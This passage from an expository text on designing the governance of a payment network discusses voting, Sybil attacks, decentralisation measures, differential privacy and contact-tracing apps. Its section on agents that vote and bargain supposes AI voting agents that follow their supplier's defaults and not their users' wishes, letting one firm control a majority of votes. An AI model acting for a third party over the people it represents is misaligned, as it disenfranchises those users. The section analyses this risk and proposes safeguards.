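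The statement's weakness is that it leaves each working group to decide by consensus what counts as a negative effect on users, so the people who admit they lack insight still make the final decision. They can consult a charity for the blind, ignore its advice and remain within the guidance. But if the charity objects that a design benefits equipment makers and harms users, it can appeal to a principle the Board has already endorsed. It could not use that argument in a body that claims to be purely technical.

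### ICANN's global election

ICANN coordinates the internet's domain names and the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another. In 2000 it let ordinary users around the world elect five members of its 19-seat board, one for each of five regions.

Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could join for free. ICANN had hoped for 5,000 to 10,000 members and received more than 158,000 applications by the end of July (ICANN, 2000). To check the applicants, it posted each one a secret number to enter online, and fewer than half did so. Voters then ranked the candidates in their region. ICANN repeatedly eliminated the last-placed candidate and transferred those votes to the voters' next choices until someone had a majority.

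| Region | Turnout | Votes | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific, including Australia | 46% | 17,745 | 38,397 |
| Europe | 48% | 11,309 | 23,519 |
| North America | 32% | 3,449 | 10,694 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 39% | 1,402 | 3,571 |
| Africa | 40% | 130 | 321 |
| All regions | 44% | 34,035 | 76,502 |

The 44% turnout is a share of only the people who had managed to join. The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*, by an observer who had also helped to design the vote, puts the number of potential voters in the hundreds of millions. It describes how a rush of applicants overwhelmed ICANN's server in the last days of registration and kept an unknown number out. Some of the letters with secret numbers never arrived, especially in poorer countries, and ICANN had addressed all the letters in the Latin alphabet.

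Because each region had one seat, a vote in Africa also counted for more than 130 times as much as one in the Asia-Pacific region. ICANN's rules required every region to have someone on the board, and the election's designers thought that a single worldwide ballot would probably elect nobody from Africa or Latin America.

Organised groups noticed how small the electorate was. According to the Carter Center, a Japanese company and some Japanese government agencies apparently solicited registrations and votes for a Japanese candidate, while media coverage and activists drew unusually many Germans. It is hard to say whether this was capture or campaigning, because the electorate consisted of whoever signed up and there is no full list of users to compare it with.

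The observer judged the election valid as an experiment, but found it almost impossible to check the integrity of the voters' list. ICANN's At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) went further and rejected email addresses as a basis for voting, because it found no affordable way to prevent fraud or capture. It proposed that individual domain name holders should pay a fee and elect six of 19 directors. These people numbered in the tens of millions, had a direct interest in ICANN's work, and already dealt with registrars, the companies that sell domain names. The proposal would have excluded internet users who did not hold a domain name.

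ICANN's *President's Report* (2002) called elections by unknown, self-selected voters "fatally flawed". It argued that there was no global electorate, that there was no consistent way to verify who people were, and that governments had a better claim to represent the public. Three weeks later the board gave up on the elections, though it left a future board free to bring them back. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002) record concern about "self-selected and largely unverifiable voters" and a decision to involve users through local organisations instead.

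Fourteen directors voted in favour, one voted against and two abstained. Karl Auerbach, whom North American users had elected, voted against and warned that replacing "one person, one vote" with qualifications would lead into very difficult territory. Three of the other four elected directors voted in favour. One of them, Ivan Moura Campos, thought people needed to take part in ICANN's work before they could vote sensibly on it. In *Diary*, Auerbach (2002) complained that the public had not seen the resolutions beforehand and that directors had received most of them only hours before the meeting.

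These records support ICANN's complaint that it could not verify its voters. They do not show that fraud decided any seat, or that a better-prepared election would have failed. The Carter Center recommended practical repairs, such as adding server capacity, offering other languages and sending applicants follow-up messages. But cost was a serious obstacle, and identifying voters is still the main problem for any global network where each person is meant to have one vote.

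### People or tokens

Many blockchain projects give each token one vote, so that people can't gain votes by opening more accounts. A holder of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 votes, however many accounts they use. If each person has one vote instead, someone can gain 999 extra votes by posing as 1,000 people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur, who introduced the term in a 2002 paper, showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to verify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. Better software therefore cannot fully protect a network that gives people equal votes and has no central authority.

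Token voting matches votes to financial stakes, since people with more tokens have more money to lose. Its supporters can therefore appeal to the idea of votes in proportion to stakes, but tokens don't measure other kinds of stake. Suppose the example network has issued a million tokens and its ten largest holders own 600,000. Under token voting, those ten could choose design E because it would raise the token's price, even if none of them ever used the network. A patient who owned no tokens would have no vote, even if their illness might become public.

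Tokens are also easy to borrow or sell, so voters may not have to live with the result. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about a billion dollars' worth of cryptocurrency and used it to obtain more than two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency. The attacker then used these votes, which were valid under the project's rules, to hand over the project's funds and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Projects can defend themselves by making holders lock up their tokens for some time before a vote, which at least gives voters something to lose.

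Recent votes show that a small share of tokens, or a few holders, can be enough to decide an outcome. In December 2025 the holders of UNI, the token of the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, approved a major change to its fees by about 125 million votes to 742. Uniswap had issued a billion tokens, so roughly seven in eight were not used to vote, although some of those belonged to the project's own treasury. In the same month, the lending project Aave held a vote on who should control its brand, and three accounts held more than half of the voting power used, according to the voting site Snapshot. Two votes are too few to represent all projects, and large accounts sometimes vote for many small holders who have delegated their tokens to them. Still, a token total does not measure how many people agreed.

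### What it costs to prove that voters are people

The alternative is proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a human who has no other account in the system. ICANN's letters were a crude version, since someone with several email addresses would also have needed several postal addresses.

Every method of checking that each voter is a different person reduces privacy or excludes somebody. Identity documents reveal a name and shut out people without them. Schemes in which existing members vouch for new ones expose who knows whom, and friends can vouch for people they have invented. The company behind World, formerly Worldcoin, uses a device that photographs people's irises and turns each image into a code, which it checks against earlier codes. Someone whose iris data is stolen can't change it as they would a password. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion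 of the biometric data that the project had collected there, partly because the project had offered people cryptocurrency in return for their consent.

Cryptography can help prevent people from voting twice while protecting their privacy. A person registers once and receives a secret. For each vote, their device combines the secret with the name of that vote to produce a one-time code, and proves that the code comes from some registered person without revealing which one. If the same person tries to vote again, their device produces the same code and the system rejects the second ballot. The code is different in the next vote, so nobody can use it to link the two ballots.

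Design P could work like this, but the method protects only the voting. Whoever handles registration still has to establish that each person is real and not already registered, and a dishonest registrar could issue secrets to people who do not exist. The method also does not stop voters from selling their secrets. The network could divide registration among several members so that no one member could invent voters, and it could let the charities vouch for clients who have no papers. Relying on the charities would bring in more people, but the network would have to trust them.

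### Whom founders write for

Many projects that vote by tokens are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These online groups run partly on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreed rules. In *The Constitutions of Web3*, Tan, Langenkamp and colleagues (2024) analysed 25 DAO constitutions and similar documents. They noted the words each section used for goals, values and rights, and grouped similar words under common labels.

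The most common goals in the documents were to create technology, spread it and create a community. These goals suit people who want to build something together, but when the documents mention who should benefit, they often refer to "humanity" or "everyone". Rights extend to fewer people. They include voting and making proposals, but members usually have to lock up cryptocurrency or voting tokens before they can propose anything. A founder can therefore promise a system for everyone while leaving a few holders to decide its direction.

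Tan and colleagues chose their sample for variety rather than size, and several of the documents copy the same template, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each goal is among DAOs in general. A constitution also states intentions, and a community may treat outsiders better or worse than its text suggests. The study is better evidence of a gap that founders easily overlook. They can easily name humanity as the beneficiary because no one objects on its behalf. The members of the example network could avoid this by listing, beside each goal, the people it should serve and how those people can object.

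### Agents that vote and bargain for people

Few customers will study the designs of a payment network, and an obvious remedy is an AI agent that reads the proposals and votes for them. Such an agent should not count as an extra voter. This fits the Internet Architecture Board's definition, under which the end user is the person, whether they use the system directly or software represents them.

The web browser is an older example of software that stands between a person and a service, which engineers call a user agent. It lets a website display its content but gives the site only limited access to the rest of the computer. Nottingham argues that because people can switch browsers fairly easily, browser makers have a reason to consider what users need. He admits that a handful of browsers don't perfectly represent so many different people. Many internet-connected household devices work only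 with their maker's software, so their owners can't switch.

An agent that votes or bargains has far more discretion than a browser. Goodin discusses human guardians who represent people unable to vote for themselves, such as children, and says they must know what is in the person's interest and be willing to act on it when their own interests differ. An AI agent can fail to meet either requirement. It may infer from a patient's past complaints about fees that the patient wants design E, when the patient has never had to think about who sees the payments. Or it may follow the wishes of the company that supplies it.

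The second failure could decide an election. Suppose everyone subject to the network's rules has one vote, and a payment firm gives 12,000 of the 20,000 customers free agents that vote for them. The firm sets the agents to prefer low fees unless the customer changes the setting, and nobody does. One company has then in effect cast 12,000 of the 22,100 votes, which is a majority. Proof of personhood would not reveal the problem, because every vote belongs to a real person.

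Equal votes would not make bargaining equal either, since customers who can afford better agents may get better terms.

The network could require agents to follow instructions that their users can read and change, let users overrule their agent's vote before the count, and make it easy to switch to another supplier. It could also require agents to abstain on anything their users have given no instructions about. This would lower turnout but keep thousands of guesses out of the result. Even clear instructions may need interpreting. If a patient tells an agent to put privacy first, the agent would still have to work out whether that means hiding payments from the other members, from the network's operators or from both.

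## Defining decentralisation, privacy and efficiency, and finding where they conflict

A patient who tells an agent to put privacy first has not given it enough to decide how to vote. The clinics have the same problem when they argue with the shops about privacy and efficiency. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who studies values in engineering, recommends translating each value into norms, and each norm into a requirement that somebody can check. In one of his examples, the value of hen welfare becomes the norm that hens need enough living space, and then the requirement of a minimum floor area per hen. In his sense, values conflict when considering each one alone leads to a different best option. Until the 100 members translate their values this way, they cannot tell whether they disagree about the network or only about what the words mean.

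### Which function, and who could control it

Nottingham defines centralisation and leaves decentralisation to be understood as its opposite. A function of the internet is centralised when one party or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" its operation or use. The definition applies to one function at a time, so a network can have decentralised record storage and centralised software development. Being able to observe a function exclusively is enough to centralise it, so the specialised operators in design E would centralise the example network even if they never refused a payment.

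Nottingham warns of chokepoints and large failures, and also lists some slower harms. A flaw in a dominant provider's software reaches everyone at once, and the provider can improve by using data its rivals lack. But some functions need a centre. Domain names work because everyone relies on one agreed list, and two people who want to chat usually need a third party to help their devices find each other. A central body also gives the public one place to direct its scrutiny. Nottingham treats whether to centralise a function as a judgement call, and he worries most about centres that nobody can replace or hold to account.

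Engineers often call a system decentralised without saying which function they mean. *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) gives the example of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared AI model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a server. People call this decentralised because the data stay on the devices. But every update passes through one server, which makes the system centralised in Paul Baran's classification of network shapes. Both descriptions are accurate, but one concerns where the data are kept and the other concerns how the network is connected. The paper therefore argues that anyone who makes such a claim should state what it is relative to, such as ownership or authority.

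### Counting the parties who could take over

A common measure, the Nakamoto coefficient, is the smallest number of parties that could together control a function. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025) ranks the parties by their share of the function and counts how many it takes, starting with the largest, to reach 51%. If four operators under design E handle 35%, 25%, 22% and 18% of payments, the coefficient is 2, because the first two handle 60% between them. Under design D, 100 members with equal shares have a coefficient of 51. But if 60 of those members rent their computers from the same cloud company, that company can switch off a majority by itself, so the coefficient for hosting is 1.

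ARK Invest and Glassnode's *Methodology And Scoring Reference* (2026) uses the measure to score three blockchains for July 2026. In Bitcoin, control depends on computing power, most of which its owners direct through groups called mining pools. In Ethereum and Solana, it depends on stake, currency that people lock up to help approve transactions. A third of the stake is enough to halt either of these two blockchains, but not to approve false records.

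| Blockchain | Share needed | Smallest group | What the number leaves out | Hardware cost of checking the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 51% of computing power | 3 | Pools don't own the machines, and owners can switch pools in under a minute | $209 |
| Ethereum | 33% of stake | 3 | The largest entity, Lido, spreads its stake over about 37 operators | $583 |
| Solana | 33% of stake | 19 | Some organisations run several of the 19, so the true figure is nearer 13 to 16 | $14,816 |

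Solana does best on the number of parties and worst on the cost of checking them, because its computers need a lot of memory. A shortage of memory chips has inflated the costs in the last column, but ARK and Glassnode estimate that Solana would have cost at least ten times as much as Ethereum even before the shortage. They score six such dimensions but don't combine them, because the weights would be arbitrary. Glassnode's *The Decentralization Spectrum* (2026), a summary of the same project, does average the six scores and puts Bitcoin first. ARK is an investment manager, which is another reason to look at the separate scores.

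The coefficient has other limits. It assumes that a group gains control once it reaches some share, which is true of approving blocks but not of, say, writing apps. It ignores everyone outside the smallest group. It also assumes that the parties are independent, so an operator could improve the figure by registering as three companies. The computers that approved transactions on Ronin, a blockchain for games, had looked like separate parties, but in 2022 attackers used a single weakness to take over most of them and stole more than $625 million.

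Some alternatives are worse, such as the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Ju and colleagues point out that it gives a system with a single owner a score of zero, which indicates perfect equality, because there are no other owners to compare. They prefer entropy, which rises when there are more parties or when their shares become more even. By that measure, most of the blockchains they studied have become more decentralised over their lifetimes, but Bitcoin's computing power has become more concentrated since late 2021.

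### When control moves elsewhere

Nottingham warns that efforts to decentralise one part of a system often just move centralisation to another part. For example, anyone can run an email server, but fighting spam has made this so much work that most people leave it to a few large providers. Those providers can then reject a small server's messages, and its owner can do little about it.

On Ethereum, the proposers who add blocks to the record can earn extra money from the order in which they place transactions. Ethereum's developers feared that proposers who were good at this would outgrow the rest. Under a scheme that separates assembling blocks from adding them, specialist builders now bid to have their blocks added and the proposer takes the highest bid, so proposers no longer need the skill. But the market for building blocks then became concentrated. No builder had more than 20% of it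 in late 2022, and two had 87.7% by September 2024, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The market was still highly concentrated in December 2025, after a newcomer had absorbed the share of one of those two builders.

Traders prefer to send their most profitable orders to builders who are likely to win, and a new builder can rarely win without them. Zhang and colleagues examined two years of transactions and found 75 streams of orders that went almost exclusively to certain builders. These streams supplied 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. The leading builders later kept their market share even when this income fluctuated, so the researchers blame the separation of jobs more than the exclusive deals. Their correlations cannot establish that cause, but they do show that a reform can spread one job among many participants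 while a few firms dominate a related job.

Users can also become dependent on a decentralised system. *The fragility of decentralised trustless socio-technical systems* (De Domenico and Baronchelli, 2019) describes a day in June 2017 when the price of Ethereum's currency on one exchange fell from about $320 to 10 cents for a few seconds. A popular sale of new tokens had clogged the network for hours, people had begun to search and post about a crash, and then one very large sale set off hundreds of automatic ones. The link between the congestion and the large sale is inferred from timing. Still, the example network could pass any test of internal decentralisation and be the one system that no clinic, shop or charity in a region can do without.

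### Two tests of privacy

*A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues, 2012) considers what people would need to do to control their own data completely. They would have to keep the data at home on their own device, run software that others had audited, and find some way to trust the hardware. Even then, they could not stop a friend from passing on what they had shared. The paper concludes that control over information is probably the wrong way to think about privacy.

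One of them, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, had proposed an alternative called contextual integrity, which holds that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Describing a flow means naming the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes. Changing any of these can turn a proper flow into a violation. For example, a clinic may tell a specialist about a patient's illness in confidence, but it may not tell the patient's employer.

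The members can test their designs this way by listing who receives what. When a patient pays a clinic under design D, 98 members with no part in the payment get a record of it. Under E a handful of operators get one, and under P nobody outside the payment does. The most decentralised design is the worst for privacy because it gives every member a copy of the record so that no single member controls it. Conversely, Nottingham notes that a third party in the middle can improve privacy by mixing many people's traffic together, or by hiding users' identities from the services they visit.

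Contextual integrity works best where norms are settled. The shops and clinics cannot use it to decide whether fraud checks are a proper use of payment records, because they disagree about that norm.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what others can learn from published results. Removing names often doesn't protect people enough. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025) recall in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* how Latanya Sweeney matched supposedly anonymous medical records to people through their postcode, birth date and sex, which also appeared in the voter register. Totals can also reveal private information. If a clinic reports 212 patients with HIV on Monday and 213 on Tuesday, and one person joined in between, anyone who knows who joined learns that person's diagnosis.

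The remedy is to add randomness to the result. A method is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if changing one person's record in any set of data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0, the change has no effect on the probabilities, so the result reveals nothing about the data. At ε = 1, it can multiply a probability by up to 2.72. Seeing the result could then raise an observer's estimate of the chance that someone has an illness from 50% to at most 73%, or from 1% to at most 2.7%.

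The limits add up across results, so ten results at ε = 1 can amount to ε = 10, which allows one person's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000. A promise about epsilon therefore means little unless it covers everything published about the same people. The guarantee also does not prevent every harm. If a study finds that smoking causes disease, insurers may charge a smoker more, whether or not that smoker took part.

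### Low cost is not Pareto efficiency

The shops want efficiency, meaning low costs, short delays and few errors. They can turn this into requirements fairly easily, such as a maximum fee per payment and a maximum time for 95% of payments to arrive.

Decentralisation tends to raise these costs even when everybody is honest, because separate copies of a record have to agree. If a broken connection splits the network in two, each half must either stop accepting some payments or risk accepting one that conflicts with a payment in the other half. No design avoids this choice, a result known as the CAP theorem. Narayanan and colleagues add that fraud detection, spam detection and search are harder when nobody sees all the data.

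Designs D, P and E are all efficient in the economists' sense, called Pareto efficiency, because each is some group's first choice and switching to another would make that group worse off. The shops therefore cannot use Pareto efficiency to argue for E. The test can rule out waste, such as a version of E with higher fees that benefit nobody, but it cannot settle who should gain at whose expense. The economist Amartya Sen also showed that it can conflict with individual rights.

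### One count, two kinds of trust

Suppose a million people use a payment system and a health charity wants to know how many of them have a certain illness. Even if everyone agrees on differential privacy with ε = 1, they still have to decide whether to trust someone with the true answers.

If participants trust a centre, it counts their answers and adds a random number before publishing the total. One person's answer can change the count by at most 1, so the noise has to make totals that differ by 1 hard to tell apart. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) describes the usual choice, the Laplace distribution. Its probability density at a distance y from the mean is proportional to e^(−|y|/b), where b sets the width. A shift of 1 changes that density by a factor of at most e^(1/b). To keep this factor within e^ε, the centre sets b = 1/ε, which here is 1. The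 variance is 2b² = 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the published total will usually be within two or three of the true count.

If people trust nobody, each person has to randomise their own answer before sending it. In randomised response, an old survey technique, each person answers truthfully with probability p and gives the opposite answer with probability q = 1 − p. A "yes" is then p/q times as likely from someone with the illness as from someone without it, and privacy requires this ratio to be at most e^ε. For ε = 1, the most informative choice is p = e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731, with q ≈ 0.269.

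If 30,000 people have the illness, about 283,000 will answer yes, most of them falsely. The charity can correct for this on average. It expects nq false answers plus p − q for each real case, where n is the number of people, so it subtracts nq from the number of yeses and divides by p − q. But the chance variation remains. Each answer has a variance of pq, and the correction magnifies the total, so the variance of the estimate is npq/(p − q)², as *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025) sets out. With the numbers filled in:

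- npq = 1,000,000 × 0.731 × 0.269, or about 196,600;
- (p − q)² = 0.462², or about 0.2136;
- the variance is about 920,700, and the standard deviation about 960.

The error of 960 is almost 700 times as large as with a trusted centre. That may be tolerable for a count of 30,000 cases, where it is about 3% of the total, but it makes the result useless for a rare illness with 500 cases. The error is larger relative to the number of people in small systems, because it shrinks only with the square root of that number. Among the 20,000 customers of the example network, it would be about 136, while the error with a trusted centre would still be 1.4.

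Beimel and colleagues use a slightly different coin, with which people answer truthfully two times in three, and get an error of about 1,414. More importantly, they prove that if everyone must protect their own answer and exchange only a few messages with the collector, the error must grow roughly as the square root of the number of people. Under those conditions, no choice of coin can remove the conflict between accuracy and doing without a trusted centre.

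If people instead rely on encryption that no realistic computer can break, each device can add a little noise to its answer and encrypt it so that the participants can unlock only the sum. Beimel and colleagues show that the error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. *Private Counting from Anonymous Messages* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a shuffler, which removes names from messages and mixes them before anyone counts them. Most devices send a single message. A few also send extra plus-ones and minus-ones, many of which cancel out in the total but make the real answers hard to pick out. The error can be made as close as one likes to that of a trusted centre, if people accept a tiny chance that the privacy limit fails.

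Engineers are trying to make a related method a common standard. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) was on its twentieth numbered draft at the IETF in October 2026. Geoghegan and colleagues observe that whoever collects such data usually wants the total, not the individual answers. A device can therefore split its answer between two servers. For example, it might split a "yes", counted as 1, into 734 and 267, which add up to 1 if the arithmetic wraps round at 1,000. Each number looks random by itself. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and only the two sums together reveal the total. Someone still has to add noise to that total.

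With these methods, people must still trust the shuffler not to record who sent what, and the two servers not to share their data with each other. In Nakamoto coefficient terms, the number of parties needed to read an individual answer rises from one to two, with very little loss of accuracy. Much of the apparent conflict in the million-person count came from a poor choice of method.

The dispute over fraud is harder to resolve through design. A shop that has lost money wants to know which customer cheated it, but a method that protects every individual in a count by definition cannot reveal this. The network could let two or three members jointly unlock the details of a single payment after a complaint, but customers' privacy would then depend on how often those members agreed to do so.

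### What it costs to let everyone choose

Efficiency can also conflict with leaving decisions to individuals. The standard example is a case the economist Arthur Pigou discussed in 1920. Two roads join the same towns. The wide one always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow one takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so every driver has a reason to choose it. When they all do, x, the share of drivers on the narrow road, becomes 1 and everyone takes 60 minutes. A planner would instead minimise the average time, x × 60x + (1 − x) × 60, which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, an average of 45. The price of anarchy is the average time when all drivers choose for themselves divided by the lowest possible average time, here 60/45, or 4/3.

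Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst case for any network of roads, however large, if delays rise in a straight line with traffic. The ratio can be higher if delays rise more steeply. For example, if the narrow road takes 60x¹⁰ minutes, it stays fast until it is nearly full and then clogs suddenly, and the ratio is about 3.5. A payment network with plenty of spare capacity would lose little efficiency by letting each service choose its own route, but one near capacity could lose a lot.

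The planner's solution is better for half the drivers and no worse for the others, so free choice here fails the Pareto test as well as the cost test. A toll could produce the same split without a planner assigning routes. If the toll on the narrow road were worth 30 minutes of a driver's time, the two roads would be equally attractive at that split. Drivers would still choose for themselves, but somebody would have to set the toll, and no driver would be better off unless the money went back to the drivers. In a payment network, the toll would be a higher fee on the busy route. That leaves open who may set fees, but nobody would need to see who pays whom.

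### What Hurwicz proved

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, seems to have addressed all three values in his work on decentralised, privacy-preserving and efficient mechanisms. He also proved a famous impossibility theorem, but his definitions do not support the conclusion that no system can have all three.

| Term | Meaning in Hurwicz's theory | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
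| Decentralised | People start out knowing only their own circumstances and learn about others through limited messages | One central auctioneer who announces all the prices |
| Privacy-preserving | What people say depends only on their own circumstances and the messages they have received | A rule that makes patients publish their medical history |
| Efficient | Pareto efficient | An outcome that leaves some people very poor |

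In these senses, the three are compatible. A competitive market has all of them under textbook conditions, where nobody can influence prices and no trade affects outsiders.

These goals can conflict when people can gain by lying. In *On Informationally Decentralized Systems* (1972), Hurwicz showed that in an economy with a limited number of traders, no rule can always reach a Pareto-efficient result, leave everyone at least as well off as if they had stayed out, and make honesty everyone's best policy, all at once.

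A single sale shows why. One member of the network can store records for another at a cost of 20, and the service is worth 80 to the buyer. The seller reports a cost to the network, and the buyer reports a value. To be efficient, the network must arrange a sale whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost. To keep both members willing, it must set a price between the two figures. Whatever price honest reports would lead to, one of them can do better by lying. If that price is above 21, the buyer can claim that the service is worth only 21, and the network must still arrange the sale and charge no more than that. If the price is 21 or less, the seller can claim a cost of 79 and must receive at least 79.

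The network can avoid this conflict by giving something up. It could fix the price at 50, which makes lying pointless but prevents a worthwhile sale between a seller with a cost of 20 and a buyer who values the service at 40. Or it could charge the buyer the seller's stated cost and pay the seller the buyer's stated value, so that neither can change their own price by lying, but someone else would then have to contribute the difference. The problem is usually smaller in large markets, where one trader can hardly change the price. Hurwicz's theorem is relevant when the members decide how services should charge each other, but it is no reason to think they must sacrifice privacy or decentralisation in the ordinary sense.

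### The dispute over contact-tracing apps

In spring 2020, governments had to choose between two designs for apps that warned people who had been near someone with Covid-19. In both, phones broadcast changing random codes over Bluetooth and stored the codes they received. The designs differed in what happened after a positive test.

In the centralised design, the infected person's phone sent a health authority's server the codes it had received. The server stored which codes belonged to which user and selected the users to warn. DP-3T, a group of mostly European researchers, developed the decentralised design. In that design, the infected person's phone uploaded only the codes it had sent out. Every other phone downloaded the list and checked it against the codes it had received, so the server never had a record of who had met whom.

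Each side had a privacy argument. Critics of the centralised design feared that a government could map everybody's contacts. Its defenders replied that the decentralised list was public, so any curious neighbour who had logged when each code arrived might work out who was infected. The centralised design therefore risked exposing more information, but to fewer parties. Epidemiologists also wanted the central data to see how the disease spread and adjust whom the app warned.

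Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, also helped settle the matter. In April 2020 they announced a shared system that supported only the decentralised design. Apple also restricted how other apps could use Bluetooth in the background. Germany switched to the decentralised design that month. Britain persisted with a centralised app until June. In trials, the app recognised about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. France kept its centralised design and unsuccessfully asked Apple to relax the Bluetooth restriction. In April 2021 the two companies blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have let infected users upload a list of places they had visited.

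The outcome protected people's contacts from their governments because two companies could overrule those governments. Those two companies were the smallest group that could control what a tracing app may do. This could satisfy someone who wanted decentralisation to limit state surveillance, but not someone who wanted no unaccountable party in charge.

The best evidence on health comes from England and Wales. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, Wymant and colleagues (2021) studied roughly the first three months of the decentralised app, when about 28% of the population used it and it sent some 1.7 million warnings. A model based on the number of warnings and how many recipients turned out to be infected estimated that the app prevented about 284,000 infections. A comparison of similar areas with more and fewer users gave about 594,000. The gap shows how uncertain the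 figure is, and people in areas with more users may also have been more careful in other ways, but both methods found a substantial benefit.

The centralised apps had weaker results. The French app sent 14 warnings in its first three weeks. Between May and November 2020, Australia's app found only 17 close contacts in New South Wales whom human tracers had missed. Apple's restriction limited the apps and New South Wales had few cases, so central data could still be useful. But these results do show that the decentralised design could work without the data its critics considered essential.

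But the decentralised design also prevented health officials from seeing whom the app had warned, so they could not phone those people, offer help, or check whether they stayed at home. Singapore had told users of its centralised system that their data would be used only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 a minister confirmed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. This clearly violated contextual integrity, because information that people had shared to protect their neighbours' health went to a different recipient for a different purpose.

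### Redesign, thresholds and trade-offs

In *Conflicting Values in Design for Values* (2015), van de Poel compares several ways to handle such conflicts. Looking for a new design sacrifices the least, so it makes sense to start there. After a flood in 1953, the Dutch government planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt estuary. The dam would have protected people but destroyed a saltwater habitat and the shellfish trade. Engineers instead built a barrier with gates that stay open and close only in a storm. It kept most of the protection and most of the habitat and trade, but cost much more than the dam would have. Shufflers and split answers are redesigns of the same kind.

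When further redesign can't reduce the conflict, the members can set a minimum for each value and reject any design that falls below one. Suppose the engineers measure the three designs as follows.

| Requirement | D | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 members needed to control the record | 51 | 20 | 2 |
| At most 5 uninvolved members see a payment | 98 | 0 | 4 |
| 95% of payments arrive within 10 seconds | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 1 second |

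Every design fails at least one requirement. If the members allow 20 seconds instead of 10, P passes and the others still fail. The person who proposes the time limit can therefore choose the winner, and the shops would be right to ask how that limit was set. Thresholds are easier to defend when they are based on something independent of the designs, such as how long a customer will wait at a till. Thresholds also make a design that only just passes all three requirements count as much as one that passes easily.

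The engineers might then get P down to eight seconds with faster computers, which would raise the fee for each payment. P would meet all three requirements, but the shops would be paying for privacy that mainly benefits the clinics' patients. The members now face a trade-off and need some way to weigh the values against each other. Cost-benefit analysis expresses everything in money, for example by asking how much patients would pay to keep a diagnosis private. Van de Poel doubts that all values can be expressed this way. People may refuse to name a price because they think it would misrepresent what they care about, and those who do name one can offer only what they can afford. The members can also compare the designs directly and ask whether hiding payments from four operators is worth an extra two cents per sale. This shows what they would give up, but a patient with HIV and a shopkeeper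 with thin margins may give opposite answers without either being mistaken about the facts.

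## Finding out what people want from the system

The clinics want to hide payments from the operators, and the shops object to paying two cents more per sale for it. Nobody has yet asked the patients and shoppers what they want. Ways to find out range from reading the network's records to bringing a few of them together for several weekends. More demanding methods give people more time to think, but fewer people will take part.

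### What people already do

The easiest evidence to gather is what people already do. If most customers pick the fastest way to pay, the network's designers might conclude that they want speed. Economists call wishes inferred from choices "revealed preferences". Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, argue that online platforms rely on this idea when they measure success by daily users or viewing time. The platforms assume that someone who watches videos for two hours wanted to and benefited from it. But a man who scrolls through a feed all evening may not consider scrolling part of a good life, and the company that runs the platform has worked hard to form the habit.

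A patient who uses a payment network because their clinic accepts no other payment reveals nothing about what they want from it. Past behaviour is also weak evidence of what people would want from designs that do not exist yet. Somebody also has to keep records of that behaviour, which reduces privacy, and under design P the network could not collect most of those records.

People's behaviour can also give conflicting evidence of what they want. *Free, easy and secure* (2025), a survey by consumer organisations in ten countries that use the euro, found that only 47% of people said they carefully read the privacy terms of their payment apps, but 62% of adults said they restricted the apps' access to their location. Someone who looked only at how many people read the terms would conclude that people care little about privacy, but the location settings suggest that they do care.

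Asking people how satisfied they are only partly solves the problem because, as Sgarro and Ramachandran point out, someone who has got used to a poor connection may report being as content as someone with a good one. They prefer Amartya Sen's approach, which considers what people are free to do as well as what they choose. For example, the network could check whether patients have another practical way to pay before treating their use of it as a sign of approval.

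### An open consultation on the digital euro

Anyone can answer an open consultation, and the organiser needs little beyond the time to read the replies. In October 2020 the European Central Bank (ECB) opened one on a digital euro, a form of central bank money that people could use for electronic payments. It ran for three months and had 18 questions, including one in which people ranked nine possible features.

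According to the ECB's *Eurosystem report on the public consultation on a digital euro* (2021), 8,221 people and organisations replied. Of those who ranked the features, 43% put privacy first, 18% security, 11% use throughout the euro area, 9% the absence of extra costs and 8% offline use. But fewer than one in ten citizens favoured anonymity, and most respondents accepted checks against illegal payments.

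The respondents were not representative of the European public. Men made up 87% of the citizens who replied, and 47% of all replies came from Germany. Relative to population, Germans replied more than eleven times as often as Spaniards. A third of the professionals came from technology companies. The ECB warned against taking the results as the prevailing view of Europeans.

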